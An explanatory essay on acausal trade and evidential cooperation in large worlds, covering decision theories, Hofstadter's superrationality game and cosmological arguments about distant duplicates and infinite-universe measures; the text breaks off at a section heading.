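# Acausal trade and decisions that depend on distant counterparts

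## What is acausal trade, and where did the idea come from?

Acausal trade is cooperation for mutual benefit between agents who can neither affect nor contact each other. Each does something the other would want because of what it infers about the other. The idea grew out of decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose, and particularly out of a long debate over whether an agent should consider only what an act causes or also what it reveals. The idea is of interest mainly because of cosmology, since a large enough universe probably contains agents whom no signal from Earth will ever reach but who reason about some decisions much as people here do. Some decision theorists conclude that people's own goals give them a reason to take those agents' wishes into account.

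Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) starts with a game. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to the others. Sending C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen players, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own payoff. They play once, and each cares only about their own bank balance. The letter also tells them that the organiser picked them because they think alike about strange problems like this one.

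Suppose that *k* of the other nineteen players cooperate. A cooperator then gets 2*k* dollars and a defector gets 2*k* + 5. Defecting is $5 better whatever *k* is, so game theorists call it the dominant option. A lone defector gets $43 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. But if all twenty players defect, they get only $5 each, whereas if they all cooperate, they get 19 × $2 = $38 each.

Now suppose the other nineteen players are exact copies of you, deciding in exactly the same circumstances. The dominance argument still holds, because your letter still has no effect on theirs, but it looks much less convincing. If the copies decide deterministically, you will all send the same letter, so *k* can only be 0 or 19, and the outcomes worth $43 and $0 cannot happen. Either everybody gets $38 or everybody gets $5, and you will learn which by deciding.

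Small differences between the copies change little, such as one having lost a childhood memory or another reading the letter in a different font. As the differences accumulate, your choice becomes weaker evidence of theirs, but even much weaker evidence can still matter. Each extra cooperator is worth $2 to you and cooperating costs you $5, so cooperating is better if you expect more than 2.5 additional cooperators when you send C than when you send D. Across nineteen other players, that is an average increase of about 13 percentage points in each player's probability of cooperating. Throughout the debate, "correlation" means how much learning your own choice changes what you expect of somebody else. Oesterheld doubts that people on Earth meet the condition very often, because they usually have better evidence about each other than their own decisions.

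### Four rules for choosing

Should that kind of expectation count at all? Decision theorists argue about this mostly through two problems.

In the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, you and a psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each of you chooses to cooperate or defect. You both know that you reason the same way. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives each of you $1,000,000 if you both cooperate and $1,000 if you both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

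The other is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before you choose, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts the million in the opaque box if and only if she expects you to take only that box, and she can't change the contents afterward.

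Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act with the best expected causal effects. You take both boxes, because the million is either there or not, and taking both gets you an extra thousand in either case. You defect against the twin for the same reason.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells you to choose the act on whose performance you would expect the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem, someone who takes one box should expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Someone who takes both should expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. So the evidential decision theorist takes one box, and cooperates with the twin. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the two rules in a way that isolates the disagreement:

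EDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s)

Here *a* is an act, *s* runs over the possible states of the world, and *u* is how good the resulting outcome is. The two formulas differ only in their probabilities. P(s | a) is how likely the state is given that you perform the act. P(s | do(a)) is how likely it is if an outside intervention sets your act without changing anything the act does not cause. Your twin is much more likely to cooperate given that you cooperate, but no more likely to if an intervention sets your act to cooperation.

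In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis argued that the two problems are one. A good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in the same situation and watch, and the most readily available replica is another person facing the same choice. Your fellow prisoner can therefore serve as the predictor, even if they are a poor replica of you. Let *r* be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, so *r* = 0.001. The two theories recommend different choices once your average confidence that you and the replica will choose alike exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, or 0.5005, which is barely above chance. This low threshold makes it easier to apply the argument to distant strangers, but it is low only because the prize is a thousand times the sacrifice. Lewis himself held that it is rational to defect however alike the two prisoners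 are, and however sure they are of deciding alike.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer proposal by Yudkowsky and Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An FDT agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but nobody who sees 7336 on one display would seriously imagine a different number on the other. Similarly, the twin runs the agent's procedure, and the predictor has an accurate model of it. So an FDT agent, like an EDT agent, cooperates with the twin and takes one box.

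FDT and EDT differ on correlations that have nothing to do with anyone's reasoning. In the standard example, smoking does no harm, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Under the simplest version of EDT, you don't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion, though under more refined versions you do. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion doesn't involve a copy of anyone's decision procedure.

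This verdict is attractive, but the theory behind it is incomplete. Levinstein and Soares concede that a full statement of FDT needs two things nobody has supplied: an account of what would be true if a fixed computation gave an output it does not give, and an account of when two algorithms are similar enough to count. You can ignore the second gap with a perfect twin, but it is nearly the whole problem with a creature on another planet whose brain has a different layout and history. EDT needs only a conditional probability, though someone still has to estimate it.

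Updateless choice means picking the policy that would have looked best before you observed anything, and then following it. In the two problems above, an updateless agent of the evidential or functional kind again cooperates and takes one box. The updateless approach is distinctive when the agent learns something before choosing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put in the million if and only if she predicted that you would take just that box upon seeing it full. Someone who sees the million and reasons from that observation will take both boxes. But the predictor will usually have foreseen this and left the box empty, so people who reason this way rarely see the million. The updateless agent takes only the box with the million, and so does the FDT agent, as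 the blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* explains in a critical discussion of the theory.

Oesterheld uses a harsher example, known as counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin lands tails, paying only loses you $100, but an updateless agent pays anyway. Many people who would willingly cooperate with their twin would refuse to pay here.

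No experiment will settle this dispute, because the theories disagree about what would have happened if people had acted differently, which nobody can observe. If you cooperate with a duplicate, a causal decision theorist can always reply that the duplicate was going to cooperate regardless and that you left money behind. Philosophers have not reached a consensus either. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and 39% towards taking both. An earlier survey that Oesterheld cites found that specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

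Causal decision theorists have one way to cooperate, which is to commit before they are copied. If you learn tonight that someone will copy you tomorrow and make you play the donation game against the copies, you can bind yourself now to cooperate, and your resolution will cause all the copies to cooperate. This doesn't work with agents in distant parts of the universe, because they won't be copied from you after you commit, so your commitment can't influence them. Cooperating with them requires one of the non-causal theories, though Oesterheld allows an exception for a weaker form of the argument under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

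### What Hofstadter's friends did

Douglas Hofstadter, an AI researcher and *Scientific American* columnist, tried a game like this on real people in 1983. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) and a short explanation. Each answer counted as a move against all nineteen other players. Two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would have made $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, but a lone defector would have made $95. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985) reprints the letter and the replies.

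Hofstadter hoped all twenty players would cooperate and expected a majority to. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors made $43 each and the cooperators $15. Robert Axelrod, whose research showed how well cooperative strategies do when the game repeats, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Sidney Nagel lost sleep looking for a reason to cooperate, found none, and defected, reasoning that nothing he did would affect anyone else. Even the cooperators' reasons disappointed Hofstadter. Chris Morgan had flipped a coin, and Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector.

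The most interesting reply came from Scott Buresh, who assumed that everybody was going through the same mental process. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, inferred that about a third of the players would cooperate, worked out the payoffs with six or seven cooperators, and defected. He predicted the count correctly by using his own mind as a sample of the group, but he did not treat his final decision as part of that sample.

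Hofstadter thought this was the mistake. If reasoning dictates an answer, he argued, it dictates the same answer to every rational player, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So the players will all choose C or all choose D, and C is better because it gets each of them $57 instead of $19. He called people superrational if they reason this way and take into account that everyone else in the group does too. He was emphatic that this involves no telepathy and no influence running backwards in time. If you change your mind about 507 ÷ 13, you change your beliefs about what other people have answered, but not the answers already sealed in their envelopes.

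This argument claims that rational players will choose alike, and that they should therefore compare the outcomes in which everyone chooses the same way and pick the better one. Lewis could accept the first claim and still defect, because he rejects the second. Causal decision theory and its rivals disagree on this same point, and the analogy with arithmetic doesn't resolve it. If the rational answer is D, then everyone who reasons correctly will choose D and receive $19.

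The other, factual difficulty is that Hofstadter's friends split fourteen to six even though they were bright and had the same letter, so whatever they had in common did not determine their answer. His payoffs also made cooperation hard to justify. A player who expects six of the others to cooperate if he defects would earn $43 by defecting. Cooperating earns more only if it raises the expected number of other cooperators above fourteen. In Oesterheld's version of the game, the required increase is only two and a half. Oesterheld also prefers to argue from similarity between decision procedures rather than from shared rationality, partly because outside a thought experiment there is no organiser to certify that everyone is rational.

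### From two prisoners to a large universe

The argument is older than Hofstadter's column. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport suggested it in a 1966 book without pressing it, and Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem already contained the case of the twins. The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended it properly in 1977. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Davis claimed that under certain conditions reason prescribes cooperation even when the prisoners play only once. In a footnote to his 1979 reply, Lewis added that partners might resemble each other through shared irrationality just as well as through shared rationality. His remark fits later versions of the argument, which require only that the partners be similar.

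Gary Drescher, a computer scientist and independent scholar, gave the idea its longest treatment in *Good and Real* (2006), a book about how choice and ethics can exist in a deterministic, mechanical universe. Drescher called cooperation through similarity "subjunctive reciprocity". He used it to justify a wide range of apparently altruistic behaviour, and noted that it does not require the person you help to be able to help you back. The book also defends the many-worlds interpretation, on which reality contains many branches with people in them. As Oesterheld observes, Drescher never applied subjunctive reciprocity to these other branches, and discussed only cooperation between agents on Earth.

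Much of the next stage took place on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. In *Transcript*, a record of a talk Drescher gave in 2009, the transcriber mentions that people on the forum had recommended the book many times. Another post, *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, says that Hofstadter's paragraph about long division contains the whole informal part of the forum's approach. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, and Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory in 2010. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, functional decision theory (FDT) generalises Dai's theory and succeeds Yudkowsky's. A few writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, suggested in passing that civilisations which never meet might cooperate on this basis.

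Oesterheld worked that suggestion out. On Earth, superrationality rarely matters much, because people can talk, watch each other and punish cheats. None of that is possible with distant agents, and there may be an enormous number of them. For example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live where little suffering remains. She can reduce it a bit further, which she values at 1, or build a flourishing society worth 100 to distant agents who also care about art and knowledge. Somewhere else, an agent devoted to art has nearly run out of interesting things to make, but its world is still full of suffering that it could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each one's generosity is evidence of the other's. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality. It is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, where a large world is any universe or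 multiverse big enough to contain many such counterparts. A counterpart's decisions must resemble yours closely enough to matter to your choice, but it need not be a duplicate of you or share your values.

### Predicting a partner, or resembling one

People often confuse ECL with another kind of acausal trade, in which each party models a particular partner. For example, two agents that know each other's source code might each adopt the policy of cooperating if and only if the other does. They may have nothing else in common, because the policy links their choices. But to predict the other, each agent has to predict the other's prediction of it, and so on without end. Programs that read each other's code can sometimes escape this loop.

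ECL requires much less knowledge than trade by mutual modelling, because you don't need to know who your counterparts are or be able to simulate them. You can use your own deliberation as the model, since agents who think like you have probably reached a conclusion similar to yours. Oesterheld regards this as a special case of acausal trade in which the correlation already exists. That is why he recommends it to humans, whereas people who discuss mutual modelling mostly have superintelligent AIs in mind. But ECL depends on agents thinking alike, so it gives you no reason to cooperate with a mind completely unlike yours, even though you could trade with such a mind if you had a good enough model of it.

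Several more conditions must hold before a game with twenty players gives anyone on Earth a reason to act differently. Counterparts have to exist, which is a question for cosmology. If there are infinitely many, there has to be a way to weigh them, because it is unclear what "more cooperation" means when the total is infinite either way. Their choices have to correlate strongly enough with choices made here, despite differences in biology, history and values that the copies in the donation game do not have. Agents have to be able to do things that others value highly while giving up little themselves, and those others have to care about places they will never see. Finally, the parties have to settle on terms without communicating. Two agents who are both determined to cooperate can still fail to benefit each other if they disagree about whose wishes count, and for how much.

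## Does the universe contain counterparts of us?

The physical argument for counterparts is mostly an argument for duplicates, the strictest kind of counterpart. It assumes that space is infinite, that matter fills it roughly evenly, that a finite region can have only finitely many distinguishable histories, and that distant regions develop independently of each other.

Given all four, the conclusion follows from elementary probability. Let p be the chance that a region the size of our observable universe has exactly the same history as ours. The chance that none of N other regions has that history is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows, however small p is. If there are infinitely many regions, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them match ours.

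The argument fails if p is exactly zero, so it matters whether the number of possible histories is finite. If histories form a continuum, ours could have had probability zero and happened anyway, just as a dart has to land somewhere on the board even though its chance of hitting any exact point is zero. If there are only finitely many histories, there is no chance that one with probability zero happens, so p is almost certainly above zero.

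### From similar histories to identical ones

George Ellis and G. B. Brundrit made an early version of the argument in 1979, and Soler Gil and Alfonseca lay out its steps in *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (2013). Ellis and Brundrit used classical relativity and assumed an infinite, homogeneous universe, which would have infinitely many planets. They also assumed that DNA-based life has a non-zero probability, and that it stays above zero if conditions differ a little from Earth's, for example in average temperature. DNA molecules can't be arbitrarily long, so there are finitely many possible organisms, and each should appear infinitely often. Ellis and Brundrit then extended the reasoning from organisms to whole planets and their histories.

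In classical physics, two histories can differ by as little as you like, so there are infinitely many possible histories. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin therefore conclude in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* that the argument supports the existence of histories very similar to ours, but not identical ones.

*Many worlds in one* (Garriga and Vilenkin, 2001) uses quantum mechanics to show that a finite region of spacetime has finitely many possible histories. It considers the region an observer can see today, back to when the universe became transparent, about 400,000 years after the big bang. It divides this region into small cells, and the possible values of each physical quantity into bins. A history lists the bin for each quantity in each cell. Classically, the cells and bins could be made smaller forever. In quantum mechanics, histories that differ too little interfere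 with each other, so they contribute jointly to one outcome instead of being alternatives. Only histories that differ enough to avoid this, called "decoherent" histories, count as different things that could have happened. The cells therefore have a minimum size, which makes the number of histories finite.

Garriga and Vilenkin also estimate the number of histories. With cells of the Planck size, roughly the scale at which known physics stops working, the region contains about 10^244 cells, and the natural logarithm of the number of histories is at most about 10^244. They consider this a gross overestimate because cells that small would probably interfere. With cells the size of an atom, the limit on the logarithm falls below 10^150.

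They give two other arguments for a finite number. One uses a conjectured limit on how much entropy a region can hold, which would also limit how many independent quantum states it has. The other applies only to minds. If minds work by discrete steps, such as neurons firing or not firing, a finite region can contain only finitely many minds taking finitely many steps, and so only finitely many sequences of thought. This narrower claim is enough for decision theory, because a counterpart has to deliberate as you do but doesn't have to match you particle by particle.

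### How inflation could make space infinite

Ellis and Brundrit had to assume that space is infinite. Garriga and Vilenkin derive this from inflation, the theory that the early universe went through a burst of extremely fast expansion. An unstable, high-energy state called false vacuum drives this expansion through its repulsive gravity. The false vacuum decays at random into ordinary vacuum, earlier in some places than in others, and the decay serves as the big bang for anyone who later lives there. Knobe and colleagues write that in practically all models, the remaining false vacuum expands faster than it decays. Inflation therefore always continues somewhere, which is why cosmologists call it eternal. The places where it has ended are "island universes", and we live in one.

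An island universe is infinite on the inside, even though the whole of space may be finite at any given moment. Both can be true because what counts as a moment differs inside and outside the island. By an outside clock, the island keeps growing at its edge forever as more false vacuum decays. People inside date everything from the local end of inflation, so for them the entire edge belongs to one instant, the big bang, including the parts that the outside clock puts in the distant future. Because the edge grows without end by the outside clock, space at that one instant is infinite for the people inside.

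Eternal inflation also produces infinitely many other islands. Tegmark (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, calls these Level II of a four-level scheme. They may have different particles, physical constants or even numbers of dimensions. The argument for duplicates doesn't need them, because a single infinite island is enough.

### How far away is the nearest duplicate?

Tegmark estimates that your nearest exact copy is about 10^(10^29) metres away. A sphere 100 light-years in radius about 10^(10^91) metres away should be identical to the one around us, so its inhabitants would have the same experiences as us for the next century. A copy of our whole observable universe should lie about 10^(10^115) metres away. For comparison, the most distant visible objects are about 4 × 10^26 metres away.

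He calculates the largest of these distances by counting possible arrangements of protons. At temperatures below 10^8 kelvin, the observable universe has room for about 10^115 protons. Each place can be full or empty, so there are 2^(10^115) possible arrangements. If each region of this size is a random draw from these arrangements, you have to search about that many regions before you expect a repeat. The regions fill a volume, so the distance, in radii of the observable universe, is the cube root of their number.

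Taking the cube root divides the exponent 10^115 by three, and converting to metres adds about 26 to it. Neither makes a visible difference at this scale, so Tegmark writes 10^(10^115) throughout. The figure for a person presumably comes from the same kind of count, since a 70-kilogram body contains about 4 × 10^28 protons and neutrons.

Tegmark calls his estimate of the distance to your nearest copy crude and extremely conservative. It assumes matter is arranged at random, but stars form planets everywhere, and life evolves on at least some of them. Tegmark puts the number of habitable planets in the observable universe at 10^20 or more, so your nearest copy is probably much closer than he estimated. Nobody knows how much closer, because nobody knows how likely a habitable planet is to produce people, let alone you.

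### Is space infinite?

Cosmologists can investigate the size of space by measuring its curvature and by looking for signs that it closes up on itself.

Cosmologists express the curvature of space as a number, Ω_k. It is zero if space is flat, negative if space is closed like the surface of a sphere, and positive if space is open like a saddle. The simplest closed space is finite, and the simplest flat and open spaces are infinite.

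The Planck satellite's 2018 data, taken alone, pointed towards a closed universe. Efstathiou and Gratton (2020), in *The evidence for a spatially flat Universe*, combined Planck with other observations and found Ω_k = 0.0004 ± 0.0018, which is consistent with a flat universe. The tighter measurements of 2026 mostly favour a slightly open universe. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines maps of distant galaxies and quasars with the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the radiation left over from when the universe became transparent, and finds 0.0021 ± 0.0011, about two standard deviations from flat. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) gives 0.0028 ± 0.0011.

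These two results share much of their data, so they don't confirm each other independently. The preference for an open universe also depends on how one handles the CMB. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) puts it at 2.4 standard deviations, but below two with a different treatment of the Planck data. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which uses the CMB and its gravitational lensing but no DESI distances, finds −0.0048 ± 0.0048, which is on the closed side and consistent with flat. A few physicists still argue that space is closed. In *New results concerning the curvature of the Universe*, Khlopov, Krasnov and Novák (2026) rely partly on the Planck-only figures and partly on their own theory of gravity, which works only in a closed universe, so the theoretical part of their argument will persuade only those who already accept the theory.

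Suppose the curvature parameter were exactly −0.0048 and space were a simple three-dimensional sphere. By the standard formula, its radius would be the Hubble distance (about 4.3 billion parsecs) divided by the square root of 0.0048, or about 62 billion parsecs. Its volume would be about 400 times that of the part we can see. A universe of that size would contain far too few planets for a duplicate of us.

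Even a perfect measurement of flatness wouldn't show that space is infinite. *The Topology of the Universe* (Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2026) calls the inference from flat to infinite a long-standing misconception. Curvature is a local property and doesn't settle the topology of space, which is how space connects up on the largest scales. The easiest example is a cube in which anything that leaves through one face comes back in through the opposite face. This space, called a three-torus, is perfectly flat and has no edge, but its volume is finite. Flat space has 18 possible topologies. In 17 of them you can return to your starting point by travelling in a suitable straight line, though some of the 17 are still infinite in other directions. Open (negatively curved) space can be finite in similar ways. General relativity does little to narrow down the topology, because its equations are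 local too.

If space closed up on a small enough scale, we would see the evidence in the cosmic microwave background (CMB). That radiation reaches us from a sphere about 28 billion parsecs across, with us at the centre. In a small universe the sphere would intersect itself in a circle, which we could see in two different directions with the same pattern of hot and cold spots around it. Several teams have searched for matching circles and found none, so the shortest trip around the universe from here is at least 98.5% of the sphere's diameter.

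Copi and colleagues stress that the limit applies only to loops that pass through our own position, and that in many flat topologies loops elsewhere could be up to six times shorter. Other statistical searches have covered only a few topologies. The methods also quickly become ineffective for larger universes. Planned CMB missions might detect a loop about 1.2 times the diameter of the sphere. Mihaylov, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmic topology. Part Va. Information content of the observable Universe*, calculate that ideal three-dimensional maps of matter could detect topologies up to 25% larger than the CMB can. A finite universe ten times wider than that would look the same to us as an infinite one, so observation can't show that space is infinite, though it might one day show that it is finite.

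Papers on cosmic topology often mention "clones" of the observer, but these are not counterparts. If the universe is a three-torus, a distant clone of the Earth is the Earth itself, seen by light that has travelled all the way around the universe, so there is still only one of you making one choice.

If space is finite, an ordinary amount of inflation will not make it large enough to contain duplicates of us. *The Universe Originating from an Empty Planck-Size Torus* (2026) describes a model in which space is a three-torus that is now 1.3 × 10^27 metres across, about one and a half times the diameter of the CMB sphere. The model reaches this size with 67.7 "e-foldings" of inflation, each of which multiplies lengths by about 2.72. Reaching 10^(10^29) metres, the size needed for duplicates, would take about 2 × 10^29 more. Duplicates therefore require either inflation that never stops or a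 space that was infinite from the start.

The case for eternal inflation is theoretical. Inflation explains why space is so flat and smooth, and it correctly describes the pattern of ripples in the CMB. But this evidence concerns how inflation ended in our own neighbourhood, and the claim that inflation is eternal extrapolates to places nobody can observe. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (Shimon, 2026) lists inflation's unsolved problems, including the finely tuned initial conditions it seems to need and the measure problem, which is the difficulty of assigning probabilities when everything happens infinitely often.

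### Evenness, finite histories and independence

There is good evidence that matter is spread evenly on large scales within the observable universe. The mass inside a randomly placed sphere varies by about 100% from place to place when the radius is 3 × 10^23 metres. Tegmark reports that the variation falls to 1% at 10^25 metres and to about one part in 100,000 at the edge of the observable universe. This rules out the old picture in which all matter sits in one clump surrounded by empty space, unless the clump extends beyond what we can see.

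Beyond that edge, evenness is an assumption. Shimon describes a universe that is very uneven on enormous scales but looks smooth to everyone who sees only a small patch, and current data can't distinguish it from the standard model. The argument for duplicates could still hold in such a universe, because it requires only that infinitely many regions started out roughly as ours did.

Soler Gil and Alfonseca mostly criticize the claims about histories. Against Ellis and Brundrit, they point out that one infinity can be larger than another. An infinite universe has as many planets as there are whole numbers, but classical physics allows more histories than that, so every planet could have a different history. They are right, which is why the classical argument can't show that exact duplicates exist.

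They then argue that even close matches have probability zero, because histories close to ours fill a finite volume in a space of possibilities whose total volume is infinite, and a finite number divided by infinity is zero. This step fails because it treats all parts of an infinite space as equally likely, which no probability distribution can do. By the same reasoning, the chance that a planet has an average temperature between 0 and 30 degrees would be zero, since temperatures have no upper limit. They add that physical systems are chaotic, so histories that start close together soon separate. That makes close matches rarer, but with infinitely many planets, matches still occur however rare they are, as long as they are possible.

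Soler Gil and Alfonseca's objections to Garriga and Vilenkin vary in quality. They say the argument assumes that space comes in discrete units, but Garriga and Vilenkin get their minimum cell size from interference between histories, which doesn't require discrete space. They also argue that matter can reach unlimited density, inside black holes and at the big bang, so the number of possible states might be infinite. Garriga and Vilenkin begin their histories well after the big bang, and put all densities above a certain limit into a single bin because no observer could tell them apart. Soler Gil and Alfonseca reply that black holes affect the galaxies around them, but they do so through their mass and spin, which can be binned like anything else. They also worry that an expanding universe might keep adding possibilities. It might over unlimited time, but the argument concerns histories up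 to the present.

Two of Soler Gil and Alfonseca's objections are harder to dismiss. First, Garriga and Vilenkin's argument relies on the decoherent-histories approach to quantum mechanics, which many physicists reject, and the alternative argument from entropy relies on a conjecture. Second, the argument requires space to be infinite, which nobody has established. Soler Gil and Alfonseca conclude that infinite repetition does not strictly follow from current physics. Garriga and Vilenkin would probably agree, since they describe their argument as far from a rigorous proof and claim only that it makes the conclusion plausible.

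Independence is the least controversial premise. Neighbouring regions share some large-scale ripples from inflation, so Garriga and Vilenkin suggest considering only regions that are far apart. Tegmark notes that if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, such regions will stay out of contact forever. Independence here means only that nothing passes between the regions, not that two duplicates facing the same choice are likely to choose differently.

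### Duplicates who choose differently

Popular accounts often go further. Tegmark has written that your copies "play out every possible permutation of your life choices", and the physicist Brian Greene has made similar claims. In *Evil Twins and the Multiverse*, the philosopher Mark Satta accepts for the sake of argument that duplicates exist, but denies that they must therefore live out every possible version of your life. Even if physics implies that you have infinitely many duplicates whose lives match yours from beginning to end, it doesn't show that any duplicate becomes a serial killer.

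Satta objects that Tegmark and Greene infer what can physically happen from what we can imagine. We can imagine a tiger that picks the lock of its cage, buys wood and a hammer, and builds a houseboat. No known law of quantum mechanics clearly forbids this, but everything we know about tigers suggests that it never happens anywhere. Similarly, we can imagine someone exactly like you weighing A against B and choosing B, but such a person might always choose A.

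Knobe and colleagues offer the possible answer that quantum mechanics gives a non-zero probability to anything that no exact conservation law forbids. If so, the houseboat exists somewhere, though extremely rarely. Satta would say that nobody has derived the behaviour of tigers or people from quantum mechanics, so there may be limits we don't know about.

Acausal cooperation depends more on how common deviant duplicates are than on whether any exist. You can infer much more about your duplicates' choices from your own if nearly all of them do what you do than if they split evenly at every decision. Satta's picture is therefore the more favourable one for acausal cooperation, which he doesn't discuss.

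### Branches instead of distances

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to Hugh Everett's work in 1957, implies that we have counterparts even if space is not large. On this view, when a quantum event could turn out in several ways, it turns out in all of them, each in a separate branch of reality. Branches that split off a moment ago contain people who were exactly you until then, while those that split off a billion years ago may contain an Earth with quite different inhabitants.

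Garriga and Vilenkin think their distant regions are less speculative than Everett's branches, because the regions are ordinary places in our own spacetime, while physicists still dispute whether the branches are real. This comparison is fair only if space is infinite. The two ideas are compatible, and if both are right, there are many branches, each with its own infinite space. Tegmark argues that the branches would then add nothing qualitatively new, since everything that happens in them also happens somewhere far away.

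### What each kind of counterpart requires

"Counterparts exist" can mean at least three things, and they need very different amounts of physics.

The most modest claim is that many agents out of our reach reason somewhat like us. This requires neither infinite space nor any theory about histories. The smallest universe allowed by searches for matching circles is about as wide as the one we see, which Tegmark estimates contains 10^20 habitable planets. On the pessimistic assumption that only one habitable planet in 10^30 ever produces creatures who can think about a prisoner's dilemma, space would have to be about 200,000 times as wide as the observable universe to contain a million such civilisations. Inflation can produce that width with twelve extra e-foldings. The main uncertainty is biological, because nobody knows how often life and reasoning arise, and the probability could be far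 lower than one in 10^30.

A stronger claim is that there are near-duplicates, people who share your memories and habits of thought except in small details. This would take a vastly larger universe. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, and thirty years last about 10^12 milliseconds, so there are about 10^23 occasions on which a neuron either fires or doesn't. Matching you on only one in ten thousand of them would still mean matching 10^19 yes-or-no facts. This overstates the difficulty, because evolution and upbringing make some patterns much likelier than others, but probably not by enough to make near-duplicates likely in an ordinary finite universe. In practice they need infinite space, or something close to it, with matter spread through it. A history merely similar to yours can have a non-zero probability in classical physics too, so near-duplicates don't depend on the quantum argument.

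The argument for exact duplicates needs all four premises, including that the number of histories is finite. Alternatively, Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics provides duplicates even if space is small, though they are identical only until they branch.

Physics therefore gives the strongest support for the existence of agents who reason only somewhat like you, but your own decision is weaker evidence of what they will do than of what closer counterparts will do.

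## How can counterparts be counted in an infinite universe?

If you have infinitely many counterparts, then presumably infinitely many of them cooperate and infinitely many defect. You can't find the fraction who cooperate by simple division, because infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (Guth and Vanchurin, 2011) illustrates the problem with the whole numbers. If you go through them in the usual order (1, 2, 3, 4, ...), the proportion of even numbers so far settles at one half. The order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, ... also includes every whole number exactly once, but it takes two odd numbers for every even one, so the proportion settles at one third.

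The order in which you count counterparts makes no difference if the list is finite, because you eventually reach the end. With an infinite list you only ever have a running tally, which can depend on the order. Picking a counterpart at random doesn't help either. As Olum (2012) points out in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, no probability distribution gives equal weight to each member of an endless list. The probabilities have to add up to one, but they would add up to zero if each were zero, and to infinity if each were the same positive number.

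A measure is a rule for assigning the missing proportions. Most measures calculate the proportions in a finite sample of the universe, then enlarge the sample without limit. The answer can depend on how the sample grows, as it did with the numbers.

Some probabilities can be defined without a measure. The philosopher John Norton illustrates this with an infinite array of fair coins (Norton (2018), in *Eternal inflation*). The physics of coin tossing gives each coin a one-half chance of landing heads, however many coins there are. But once they have all landed, you can count two heads for every tail, or two tails for every head, and never run out of either. Similarly, you might know how likely a particular kind of counterpart is to cooperate, but it is harder to say how common that kind is compared with the others.

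### Inside one island universe

Counting is fairly easy inside a single island universe, an infinite region where inflation has ended, as long as conditions there are statistically the same everywhere. If we count the counterparts of each kind inside a sphere around the Earth and keep enlarging the sphere, their proportions converge. An astronomer on a distant planet who does the same around her own home will get the same proportions. Listing two cooperators for every defector could still give a different answer, but that requires sorting people by their choices before counting them, whereas the spheres select people only by location.

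Tegmark (2007), in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, calls the problem mild and treatable for a single island but severe for many. A sphere growing inside one island never reaches the others, because each island is infinite and the space between them is still inflating. If close counterparts are common in some islands and rare in others, you have to decide how much weight to give each island, which again requires comparing infinities.

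Exponential growth makes this problem worse. In ordinary flat space, the outermost kilometre of a huge sphere contains a negligible share of its volume, so the exact position of the edge hardly matters. But if a population doubles every year, about half of everyone who has ever lived was born in the last year, whenever you stop counting. The volume of an eternally inflating universe also grows exponentially. However late you draw the boundary, much of what you count lies close to it, so the count depends on how you draw it.

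One response is to count within growing spheres inside each island and weight the islands by a separate rule. Olum reports that physicists have mostly abandoned these "pocket-based" measures. One reason is that they give nearly all the weight to islands where the ripples in the early universe were either far larger or far smaller than in ours. Another is that islands collide, so they aren't really uniform inside.

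### Stopping the clock

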